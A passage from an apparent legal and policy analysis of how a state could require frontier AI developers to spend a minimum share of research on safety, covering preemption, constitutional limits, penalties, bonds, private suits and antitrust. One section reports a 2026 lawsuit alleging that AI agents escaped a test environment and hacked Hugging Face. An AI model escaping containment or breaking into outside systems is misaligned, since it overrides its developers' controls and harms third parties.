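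Anthropic's draft **AEGIS Act** covers much the same ground. Baker Botts lists risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting as the areas where the Act would override some state laws. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the Act would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. California could probably still fine Developer A for spending less than the floor. If the state tried to suspend the company's models instead, the company would argue that the real reason was catastrophic risk.

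The AEGIS wording may change. After the draft leaked in October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called its preemption language "not precise enough" and promised a revision. In June, Anthropic had written that Congress should displace state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the company's own proposals. Bores, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that the draft did not meet this standard.

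| Federal proposal | Becker's duty to spend | His reporting and verification duties |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Probably displaced for three years | Displaced for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably survives | Mostly displaced |
| AEGIS draft | Probably survives | Mostly displaced |
| Trahan's planned rewrite, if it displaces only weaker state laws | Survives | Probably survive |

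*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had their own draft, which would also override state AI laws. If Congress wants a federal safety law but does not object to state research floors, it can allow them with one sentence: "Nothing in this Act prevents a State from setting, or verifying compliance with, a minimum share of spending on safety research."

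### Whether California can regulate research done in Texas

Even without a federal AI law, the Constitution limits state laws that affect interstate trade. Courts have long inferred from Congress's commerce power that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause because it applies when Congress has not acted.

The leading case is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let stand a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. California voters had passed the ban, which mainly affected farms elsewhere because nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws that have the practical effect of controlling business in other states.

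The outcome is less certain under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this point by five votes to four, but six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test, and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Justice Amy Coney Barrett was one of those five, but she voted for California because she did not think judges could weigh pork prices against animal welfare. A case with better evidence of the burden, or with benefits that judges find easier to measure, could come out differently.

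*Ross* helps California, but a research floor differs from the pork law in two ways. First, the pork law regulated a product that people bought in California, while a floor would regulate a company's budget. Second, farmers could keep separate herds for California and raise the rest as they liked, but Developer A cannot spend 10% on safety for its Californian customers and 4% for everyone else, because all of them use the same models.

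New York has regulated company-wide budgets in a similar way for decades. It requires life insurers that sell policies there to substantially comply with its limits on sales expenses nationwide. This shows that a large state can make such a rule work, but it is weak legal support for a floor on safety research spending, because Congress largely exempted insurance from the dormant Commerce Clause in 1945.

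The Ninth Circuit has also struck down part of a California law that required residents who resold a work of art to pay the artist 5% of the price, even if the sale took place in New York. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the court held that California could not regulate those out-of-state sales. It relied on the broader rule that *Ross* later rejected, but *Ross* left open whether a state can directly regulate transactions that take place entirely elsewhere.

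How much of this matters depends on the base. Suppose Developer A spends $20bn on research, $12bn of it in California and the rest in Texas. It spends $0.8bn on safety research, $0.6bn of it in California, and earns $5bn, or 12.5% of its revenue, from Californian customers.

| Design of a 10% floor | Developer A's floor | Shortfall | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research by any frontier developer in the country | $2bn | $1.2bn | Fails for companies with no Californian business |
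| All research by companies that sell in California | $2bn | $1.2bn | Probably survives, but untested |
| Research done in California | $1.2bn | $0.6bn | Survives |
| All research, scaled to Californian sales | $250m | $150m | Probably survives |

The last row counts 12.5% of Developer A's safety research, or $100m. If the law counted all $0.8bn, the company would already comply.

The floor on research done in California is the most likely to survive a court challenge, but it is also the easiest to avoid. If Developer A moved $6bn of capability research to Texas, its Californian base would fall to $6bn and its floor to $0.6bn. Developer A would then comply without doing any more safety research, and California would lose the jobs that moved.

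A floor on sellers is harder to escape. Developer A could avoid it only by giving up its Californian customers, who bring in $1.5bn of profit a year at a 30% margin. Complying would cost it $480m on the assumptions used earlier. This is the strongest design for producing research. If challenged, California would argue that it may set terms for companies that choose to sell there. The scaled version copies how states divide a national company's profits for tax purposes. It reduces the conflict with other states but would produce only an eighth as much additional research.

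Whichever base California picks, the law should count qualifying research wherever the company does it. If it credited only safety research done in California, or only grants to Californian universities, a court would almost certainly strike that part down as discrimination against out-of-state research.

Several state floors would also be harder to defend than one. State Sen. Josh Becker believes California can set standards for other states to follow, according to his office's *Becker helps lead the way for AI controls*. If New York copied his definition and percentage, the same $2bn of research would satisfy both states. But if New York required 10% for research on bias and privacy, Developer A would owe $4bn in total, which it could cite as evidence of an excessive burden. California cannot control what New York does, but it can avoid adding to the burden by giving credit for research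 that other laws require.

A Californian statute could deal with most of these risks in three paragraphs:

> (a) Each fiscal year, a large frontier developer that offers a frontier model in California shall spend at least 10 percent of its research expenditures on qualifying research.
>
> (b) The developer may count qualifying research done anywhere, including research that another law requires.
>
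> (c) If federal law displaces the reporting or verification duties in this Act, paragraph (a) remains in force.

Paragraph (b) does not help if another state uses a completely different definition, since research on privacy would not qualify in California. Paragraph (c) is meant for a federal law such as the FRONTIER Act, which might leave the duty to spend in place but not the audit.

### California's two-thirds rule for taxes

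California's constitution adds another obstacle by requiring two-thirds of the members of each house to approve a bill that raises anyone's taxes. That is 54 of 80 in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate, compared with 41 and 21 for an ordinary bill. Since voters approved Proposition 26 in 2010, "tax" has meant any charge the state imposes, with a short list of exceptions. If someone challenges a charge, the state has to prove that an exception applies.

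A plain floor should not count as a tax, because Developer A would spend the money on its own research. In *Schmeer v. County of Los Angeles* (2013), a state appeals court held that ten cents shops had to charge for a paper bag was not a tax under the similar definition for local governments, because the shops kept the money.

The answer changes if money goes to the state. Becker might want to let a company pay its shortfall into a public research fund instead of doing the research. Developer A could then lawfully choose between doing $1.2bn of research and paying $1.2bn, and a court would probably call the payment a tax. The tax would be invalid if the legislature had passed the law by a simple majority.

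Proposition 26 exempts fines and penalties for breaking the law. The legislature could therefore declare the shortfall unlawful, impose a penalty for it, and direct the penalty to the same fund. Congress might prefer to call the charge a tax, for the reason given in *NFIB*, so a drafter who copies a clause from a federal bill into a California one needs to check what the clause calls the charge.

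Another exception covers the reasonable cost of inspections and audits, so California could charge developers for checking their returns. The November panel proposed a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing cluster. This exception would probably not cover that surcharge, because running a cluster is not part of the cost of auditing, so the surcharge would probably need a two-thirds vote.

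Democrats have held more than two-thirds of both houses in recent years, so the rule would not necessarily stop a research fund, but a few Democrats could block the fund. Becker could protect the floor by putting any optional payment in a separate bill, so that the duty to do the research needs only a simple majority.

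## Setting penalties that outweigh the savings

A fine deters Developer A only if the company expects to lose at least as much by breaking the rule as it gains. Call the gain S, the fine F, and the chance that the government detects and proves the breach p. The company's expected loss is p × F, so the fine deters if

pF ≥ S, or F ≥ S/p.

Developer A saves $1.2bn by ignoring its shortfall. If the probability of being penalized, p, is 0.5, the fine must be at least $2.4bn to offset the saving.

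The fine can be smaller if the company must also do the missing research once the government catches it, because it then loses the saving as well. The condition becomes p(F + S) ≥ S, which rearranges to

F ≥ S(1 − p)/p.

With the same numbers, the minimum fine is $1.2bn.

Both results assume that safety research is worth nothing to Developer A and that the company's other research is worth exactly what it costs. If each dollar of safety research is worth 60 cents to the company, as in earlier examples, S is $480m and the two fines fall to $960m and $480m. But a regulator can't observe that value, so it is safer to start from the full shortfall.

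The required penalty is higher if skipping safety research also speeds up development. Suppose the extra $1.2bn of capability research lets Developer A release a model ten weeks early, and the model brings in $5bn a year in sales. That adds about $1bn in sales, or $300m of profit at a 30% margin. Developer A keeps this gain, G, even if it does the missing research two years later, because its rivals cannot recover those ten weeks. The condition is then F ≥ (S(1 − p) + G)/p.

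| Chance of proving the breach | Fine alone, no head start | Fine if the company also makes good the shortfall | The same, with a $300m head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.3bn | $0.1bn | $0.5bn |
| 50% | $2.4bn | $1.2bn | $1.8bn |
| 20% | $6bn | $4.8bn | $6.3bn |
| 10% | $12bn | $10.8bn | $13.8bn |

Good audits therefore reduce the need for large fines. If a company openly reports 4%, the regulator already has proof of the shortfall, so the largest fines are needed only for companies that hide one.

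### What present laws would charge

A legislature might add a floor to an existing law and leave the fines as they are.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of Developer A's $1.2bn shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1m per violation | 0.08% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | 0.25% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover ($1.2bn) | 100% |

SB 53's penalty clause, California *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, ties the amount to the severity of the violation and lets only the attorney general sue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill set a $10m maximum, but even that is under 1% of the shortfall.

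Only the EU's maximum fine reaches the $1.2bn that the formula requires when p is 0.5, the company makes up its shortfall and there is no head start. But the Commission would have to impose the maximum every time. California's initiative 25-0034 would also have linked fines to revenue.

A low maximum matters less if one breach counts as many violations. SB 53's penalty clause does not define a single violation. If the law contained a floor, a court could count a missed year as one violation ($1m), or count each of 40 mislabelled projects ($40m) or each day ($365m). California's AI Transparency Act, which covers identifying AI-generated content, counts each day as a violation, but at $5,000 each under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, or about $1.8m a year. A California product-labelling law, *Public Resources Code section 49653*, sets a daily fine of up to $2,500, with a ceiling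 of $100,000 per violation, and treats all units of the same product on sale on one day as a single violation.

Counting projects would encourage Developer A to bundle them together. Counting days fits badly too, since nobody knows whether a company has missed a yearly total until the year ends. A drafter can avoid both problems by tying the fine to the shortfall:

> (a) A shortfall for a fiscal year is one violation, however many projects or group companies contribute to it. (b) The civil penalty may not exceed the shortfall, or twice the shortfall if the developer knowingly concealed it. (c) Within that limit, the court shall consider the seriousness, persistence and wilfulness of the violation.

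Paragraph (c) borrows from California's antitrust law, where the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1* lists these factors among others.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California is already trying to penalize a frontier developer under laws that predate frontier AI. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

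Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

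The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000. Bonta could ask for far more by counting every misleading statement, or every customer who read one. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

A court order could matter more than the fines. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted in Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), says the exchange of evidence before trial could also help by producing a fuller account of what happened.

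A judge could hardly read a 10% research share into a ban on "unfair" practices, but OpenAI could agree to one in a settlement. Volkswagen similarly agreed in 2016 to invest $2bn over ten years in charging stations and other support for electric cars, as part of a settlement over cheating on emissions tests. If California enacted Becker's floor, missing it would also be an "unlawful" practice, so the attorney general could seek a court order against Developer A even if Becker's bill provided only for fines.

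### Sanctions other than fines

A statute could require developers to pay any reported shortfall automatically into a public research fund, much as insurers refund premiums when they miss the medical loss ratio. Developer A would lose its saving, and someone else would do the research. Developer A would probably prefer to do the research itself, because moving $1.2bn to its own safety team costs it only $480m on the earlier assumption, while paying the fund costs the whole $1.2bn.

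Daily fines suit a continuing refusal to comply, such as failing to pay the fund or hand over records. At 5% interest, Developer A gains about $164,000 for each day it delays a $1.2bn payment, so a fine of $1m a day is ample. Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's minimum fine, that rate would not make the company do the research itself, which would take a fine of about $3.3m a day.

A hold on new releases removes the head start directly. If Developer A gained ten weeks, a ten-week hold cancels the gain without anyone having to estimate its value. However, customers have to wait for the better model, and the company can keep using it internally. California would need a new power to impose a hold over a funding shortfall. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the emergency shutdown power recommended by Newsom's panel would apply when companies refuse to contain systems that go awry.

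A court can also appoint a monitor, an outsider who watches the company and reports to the judge. A federal judge appointed one for Apple in 2013, after finding that it had conspired to raise e-book prices. Apple objected to the monitor's fee of $1,100 an hour, but an appeals court let him stay. A monitor at Developer A could check project codes and computing logs throughout the year, which would make it much harder to hide another shortfall.

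Officer liability puts pressure on the people who make the decisions. An executive who wilfully certifies false accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5m fine, although prosecutors have seldom used this provision. In a June 2026 civil complaint over ChatGPT's alleged dangers, the Florida Attorney General's Office seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. It is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Companies can often reimburse their executives for such penalties, so a statute should forbid this, as American law does for fines on executives who bribe foreign officials.

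### India's 2% rule

India has the best-documented rule requiring companies to spend a share of their profits. Since 2014, section 135 of its Companies Act has required larger companies to spend at least 2% of their average net profit over the previous three years on social causes such as education and health. At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why in its annual report. In January 2021, the government brought into force penalties and a requirement to transfer unspent money.

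Suppose a company's average profit is ₹10bn. It must spend ₹200m but spends only ₹120m, which leaves ₹80m. If ₹50m belongs to a multi-year project, the company must move it to a special bank account within 30 days of the year's end and spend it within three years. The other ₹30m goes to a government-approved fund, such as the prime minister's relief fund, within six months. Anything left in the special account after three years also goes to such a fund.

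A company that doesn't make the transfer faces a penalty of twice the missing amount or ₹10m (a little over $100,000), whichever is lower. Each responsible officer faces a penalty of a tenth of the missing amount or ₹200,000, whichever is lower. Twice the missing amount matches the formula when p is 0.5, but the cap takes effect once the missing amount passes ₹5m, so a company that kept back the whole ₹80m would pay only ₹10m. A drafter should copy India's transfer rule but leave out the cap.

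The rule raised spending even before it had penalties. Dharmapala and Khanna (2018), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that companies spending less than 2% increased their spending under the original comply-or-explain version. According to official figures, total spending rose from about ₹101bn in 2014–15 to about ₹250bn in 2019–20, then more slowly to about ₹266bn in 2021–22, the first full year of the new penalties. Rising profits explain some of the early growth, and the pandemic makes the later figures hard to interpret. Still, many companies evidently complied for reasons the deterrence formula leaves out, such as reputation or respect for the law.

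Dharmapala and Khanna also found that large companies already spending more than 2% cut back. A safety research floor could have the same effect. If a rival with Developer A's budget now spends 12% on safety research and treats 10% as the new norm, it will spend $400m less. India now lets companies count excess spending towards the next three years' duty, which is fair to early spenders but does not stop them from cutting back later.

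### Why severe sanctions go unused

In 2019, India's parliament also approved prison terms of up to three years for officers of companies that failed to comply. Businesses protested, and the government never brought the clause into force. Parliament replaced it with the civil penalties the following year.

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, argues that a regulator with only a drastic sanction will hesitate to use it, because shutting a company over a moderate breach hurts workers and customers and looks unfair. Companies know this and discount the threat. Suppose losing its licence for a year would cost Developer A its entire $12bn profit, but the regulator proves half of all breaches and revokes a licence in only 5% of those cases. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.05 × $12bn, or $300m. If the regulator instead imposed a $2.4bn fine for every breach it proved,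 the expected loss would be $1.2bn.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose an enforcement pyramid. Most cases stay at the wide base, where the regulator uses persuasion. If a company resists, the regulator moves up to warnings, then civil penalties, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and finally licence revocation. It moves back down when the company cooperates. The severe sanctions at the top give companies a reason to settle matters near the bottom.

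If the regulator moved up the pyramid only one step per annual return, Developer A could gain several years of faster development. At every step in the following ladder, the regulator therefore recovers the full shortfall, and only the additional sanction increases.

| What Developer A does | Sanction | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its first shortfall | Makes it up the following year | $1.2bn of extra safety research |
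| Does not make it up, or falls short again within five years | Pays the shortfall plus 25% into a research fund | $1.5bn |
| Falls short a third time within five years | Makes the same payment, pays a fine equal to the shortfall, and accepts a monitor | $2.7bn plus the monitor's fees |
| Hides a shortfall | Pays the shortfall into the fund and a fine of twice that amount; officers who knowingly signed face prosecution | $3.6bn |
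| Disobeys a court order to pay | Releases no new models until it pays | About $96m of sales a week |

The first step allows for honest disagreements over what counts as safety research. The 25% surcharge in the second step is $300m, which cancels the advantage of the ten-week head start. A company that hides its shortfall goes straight to the fourth step, where the $2.4bn fine deters if the chance of proving the breach is at least 42%.

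### The right to a jury

A federal agency cannot simply collect these fines, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in civil cases of the kind that English common-law courts once heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission had violated this right by imposing a fraud penalty through in-house proceedings, mainly because a civil penalty punishes wrongdoing instead of restoring what someone lost. The similarity between securities fraud and common-law fraud confirmed the result.

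The Court described a lawful alternative in June 2026, in two cases about fines on wireless carriers that had failed to protect customers' location data. TV Technology's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Authority to Levy Fines* reports that the fines on the carriers totaled nearly $200m. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the procedure, by eight votes to one, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can issue an order stating a fine, but the company need not pay until the Justice Department wins a new jury trial. Until then, no interest accrues, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings.

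An AI agency could follow the same procedure, but it would have to adjust the penalty ladder. If Developer A disputes a finding, the agency should not count it as a first shortfall until a court confirms it, and daily fines for non-payment should start only after the judgment. A false return is close to common-law fraud, so *Jarkesy* applies to it most clearly. An order to make up missing research is more like an injunction, which judges have traditionally granted without a jury. Congress could also charge the shortfall as a tax, if the charge passed the test in *NFIB*, because revenue collection is one of the historic exceptions to the jury right.

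Jury trials also affect the deterrence formula. If the agency finds half of all hidden shortfalls and the Justice Department wins suits over four-fifths of those, p falls to 0.4 and the necessary fine rises to $2.55bn, more than the ladder's $2.4bn. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could instead let an agency bring its own suits.

States have more freedom to impose penalties without a jury because the Seventh Amendment does not apply to their courts. In *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that a judge decides penalty claims under the Unfair Competition Law, so Bonta can pursue the penalty claims under that law in his case against OpenAI without a jury.

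### Excessive fines

The Eighth Amendment bans excessive fines, and *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) applied that ban to the states. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the ban protects companies, but a drafter should assume that a fined developer will rely on it.

The leading case is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the United States with $357,144 in cash without declaring it, and the government wanted to keep it all. The Supreme Court refused, five to four, because the forfeiture was "grossly disproportional" to the offence. The money was lawful, he could have taken it abroad if he had reported it, and the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000.

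Developer A would argue that a false return is likewise only a reporting offence. The government could reply convincingly that the company also kept $1.2bn that the law required it to spend on safety research. A fine of twice that amount is still close to the gain, and the False Claims Act already allows triple damages. A fine based on turnover is riskier for small breaches. If Developer A were only $10m short, a fine of 3% of its revenue would be 120 times the shortfall.

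The same limit applies to an agency that tries to make up for weak audits with very large fines. If the agency has a 10% chance of proving the breach, the formula requires a fine of $13.8bn, more than eleven times Developer A's shortfall. A court could reasonably find that disproportionate, even though a smaller fine would leave the company better off breaking the law.

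## Bonds, private suits and contracts between developers

Fines work only if a regulator is willing to impose them. Legislators can rely less on regulators by requiring developers to put up money in advance, or by letting private parties sue developers that spend less on safety research than the law requires. Developers could also bind one another by contract without new legislation, although antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to.

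### Posting a bond

A surety bond is a promise by a financial company, the surety, to pay if its customer breaks an obligation. Suppose the law requires Developer A to post a $2bn bond each year, enough to cover its whole floor. At an assumed premium of 2%, the bond costs Developer A $40m a year, or 0.1% of its revenue. If Developer A falls $1.2bn short, the surety pays that amount into a public research fund and then recovers it from Developer A.

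Because the surety expects Developer A to repay it, the premium mostly reflects the risk that the company goes bankrupt and is a weak indicator of whether it neglects safety research. The bond mainly changes when a solvent developer pays. The company must pay the $1.2bn before it contests the finding in court, whereas without a bond it could keep the money during the case.

If the agency holds the bond, an official still has to demand payment. A statute can remove that choice by naming a trustee, such as a bank, and fixing the trigger:

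> (a) If a developer has not made up a shortfall by the end of the following fiscal year, the trustee shall demand payment of the amount the independent verifier certifies, unless a court orders otherwise.
>
> (b) The developer shall restore the bond to its full amount within 30 days of any payment.

This gives the verifier's signature a value of up to $2bn, so the developer should not choose the verifier.

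Finding a surety could be difficult. Federal rules generally stop a surety from giving the government a bond larger than 10% of the surety's capital unless others share the risk. A $2bn bond would need a surety with at least $20bn of capital, or a group of smaller ones. Developer A could deposit $2bn in cash instead, but if money earns 4% on deposit and 10% in the business, it would forgo $120m a year in returns.

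American coal mining shows the risk of weak security. Since 1977, federal law has required surface mines to post a bond large enough for the regulator to restore the land if the company does not. But the law lets regulators accept "self-bonds", which are the company's own promise to pay, from companies that look financially sound. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy had about $2bn of self-bonds between them when they filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. Wyoming had accepted $411m in self-bonds from Alpha, and settled for a priority claim to $61m during the bankruptcy. The companies later replaced most of their self-bonds with outside security, so taxpayers avoided the worst outcome. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended abolishing self-bonding.

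A rich AI developer would probably ask for the same privilege. Legislators should refuse, because many frontier developers lose money and rely on investors, so their finances could deteriorate quickly.

Officials may not draw on security even when an outside party provides it. When the coal operator ERP Environmental Fund collapsed in 2020, West Virginia's environment agency asked a court to appoint a receiver because it feared that forfeiting the bonds and taking over the mines would overwhelm the state's reclamation fund. A research fund carries less of this risk because it can spend whatever it receives and has no damaged land to repair.

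### Who could sue

Congress often lets private parties enforce a law when the government does not. Under the Clean Water Act, a citizen can sue a polluter after 60 days' notice, unless the government is already prosecuting the case diligently. The court can order the polluter to pay penalties to the Treasury and cover the citizen's legal costs.

A plaintiff in federal court also needs standing, which means a concrete personal injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), people living near a river had standing because their concern about mercury discharges kept them from swimming and fishing there. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe shares that fear with everyone else and has no comparable personal injury to show.

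*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) makes such a claim even harder. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the false alerts. The others could not claim damages merely because someone might have seen their alerts.

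A serious and imminent risk can still support a request for a court order. But the citizen would have to show that Developer A's failure to fund $1.2bn of research creates that risk, when nobody knows what the research would have found. Congress cannot solve this problem by giving every citizen a right to see the law obeyed, because the Court rejected that approach in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992).

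| Possible plaintiff | Injury | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen who fears a catastrophe | A risk shared with everyone | Probably no standing |
| Victim of an attack by AI agents | Actual loss | Proving that the missing research would have prevented it |
| Researcher denied a report that the law makes public | Missing information | Can obtain the report but not the research |
| Rival that met the floor | Sales lost to a faster competitor | Proving how many |

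A rival developer has the best case. If Developer A releases a model ten weeks early because it skipped safety research, the rival can estimate how many customers it lost as a result. The rival also has the money and expertise to sue, though it might prefer to keep quiet if it has also fallen short on safety research. Whistleblowers under the False Claims Act avoid the standing problem because the government assigns them part of its claim.

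The federal standing rule does not bind state courts, so California could let any resident sue there. The state's Unfair Competition Law once let anyone sue on the public's behalf, and some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over technical violations. In 2004, voters restricted private suits under the law to people who had lost money or property. A right to enforce the floor would carry less risk of such abuse, because it would apply only to a few very large companies and the payment could go to the research fund.

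European law is more open to suits by rivals. In *Muñoz* (2002), the Court of Justice held that a fruit trader must be able to sue a competitor for selling grapes in breach of EU quality rules. If an EU regulation set a minimum level of spending on safety research, a developer that met it could cite that case in a suit against one that did not.

### A contract between developers

Several developers could agree by contract to each spend at least 10% of their research budgets on qualifying research. Each would make its promise in exchange for the others' promises, an element that OpenAI's 20% pledge lacked. A neutral verifier would check the accounts, and arbitrators would settle disputes in private to protect trade secrets.

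The parties would normally fix the damages in advance, because a developer could not easily prove how much it lost because a rival neglected safety research. Courts refuse to enforce the agreed sum if they consider it a penalty. Section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, requires the amount to be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it.

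Suppose the contract makes Developer A pay its rivals the full $1.2bn. The ten-week head start earned the company $300m of profit, only some of it at the rivals' expense, so the fixed sum would be at least four times their loss. A judge could well strike down the clause and leave the rivals to prove their actual damages. California law makes such clauses somewhat easier to enforce between businesses, because the party that wants to escape the clause must show that it was unreasonable when they signed.

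English law gives the parties more freedom. In *Cavendish v. Makdessi* (2015), the seller of an advertising group broke a promise not to compete with the buyer and stood to lose up to $44m of the sale price. The UK Supreme Court upheld the clause imposing this loss, holding that a sum is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. Developers have an obvious interest in making sure that nobody gains by cutting safety research, and the $1.2bn equals the amount Developer A failed to spend.

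Drafters can reduce the dispute by making payment part of the bargain from the start. Each developer could pay $500m a quarter into an escrow account at a bank and get money back as the verifier certifies its qualifying research. Developer A would recover $0.8bn over the year, and the remaining $1.2bn would go to a research fund. Because the duty to pay arises before anyone breaks the contract, the penalty rule is less likely to apply, although judges can look past the form to the substance.

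The research fund should also have the right to enforce the contract, because if three of four developers fall short, none of them will want to start an arbitration.

The best-studied contract of this general type is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, measured against world economic output. A threshold of 1% of that output would be about $1.2tn a year today, a hundred times Developer A's profit. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that directors could probably agree to this lawfully, because courts give them wide discretion over corporate giving. They also argue that a company would give up little by making the promise early, while the windfall still looks unlikely.

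A safety research contract has no such delay and would cost Developer A $480m in the first year on the earlier assumptions. Directors would find that expense easier to justify if their rivals accepted the same burden. But a research contract between rivals affects how they compete, unlike the Windfall Clause, which works as a single company's promise about money it has already earned.

### Why antitrust law is an obstacle

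The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without examining their effects, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could count as a restriction on output, which courts condemn without examining its effects if its only purpose is to limit output.

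A minimum safety share does not directly limit what anyone builds, but Developer A would probably comply by cutting its other research by about 6%, from $19.2bn to $18bn. A plaintiff would describe the contract as a promise by rivals to compete less hard on capability.

The developers could not defend their agreement by arguing that too much competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defence because Congress had already chosen to favour competition. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against competition.

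A better defence would show that the contract improves competition. Customers cannot easily tell how much safety work went into a model, so a verified common standard might help them compare suppliers. The plaintiff would reply that each company could publish its own audited share without agreeing on 10%.

Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow development together with one to invest jointly in safety while each company sets its own timetable. A contract can stay closer to the second:

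> (1) Each party shall spend at least 10% of its research expenditures on qualifying research, and may spend more.
>
> (2) Each party shall decide alone what to build, when to release it and at what price.
>
> (3) The verifier shall tell the other parties only whether a party has complied.

Paragraph (3) matters because rivals who see each other's research budgets can coordinate in other ways. No court has approved an agreement of this kind, even with these terms, and arbitration would not make an illegal one enforceable.

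### Joint research and state supervision

Developers face less antitrust risk if they set up a joint laboratory than if they agree to spend a common percentage on safety research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge genuine joint research ventures by the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition. Successful antitrust plaintiffs normally receive three times their loss, but if the partners notify the government within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff can recover only the actual loss.

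Developer A could reach 10% by moving $1.2bn into such a laboratory. The agreement would set A's contribution to the shared work but not its overall research share. This matters because the Act generally does not protect agreements that require or restrict the partners' other research, so it would probably not cover a developer's promise to spend 10% in its own laboratories. Holland & Knight also say the Act only partly protects pacing agreements.

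Companies can also use joint research to do less. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of using a research-sharing agreement to avoid competing on pollution-control research. The carmakers settled without admitting the claim. A joint AI safety laboratory should therefore leave its members free to run rival projects and publish their own results.

State supervision offers broader protection. Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court has exempted anticompetitive arrangements from federal antitrust law when a state adopts them as its own policy. If private companies carry out the policy, the state must clearly authorize the arrangement and actively supervise it. California could pass a law allowing developers to agree on research shares, but state officials, not a private verifier, would have to review the terms and be able to reject them. In *North Carolina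 State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), even a state board did not qualify for the exemption, because practising dentists controlled it and the state did not supervise its campaign against cheaper teeth-whitening services.

At the federal level, an approved section 708 agreement gives its members an antitrust defence. Congress could also avoid the antitrust problem by enacting the floor, since companies that each obey a statute are not agreeing with one another. Developers can lobby for that statute together, because antitrust law does not punish joint requests for legislation.

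### The September 2026 call for a pact

On 4 September 2026, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the lawmakers behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, asked developers to agree among themselves to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, published by Senator Wiener's office, describes a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate jointly and outsiders would verify. The lawmakers did not ask for a minimum share of resources for safety research, which would be easier to defend under antitrust law than a slowdown. KTVU quotes them as saying that the pact should not replace government action, but that AI is likely to advance faster than governments can respond.

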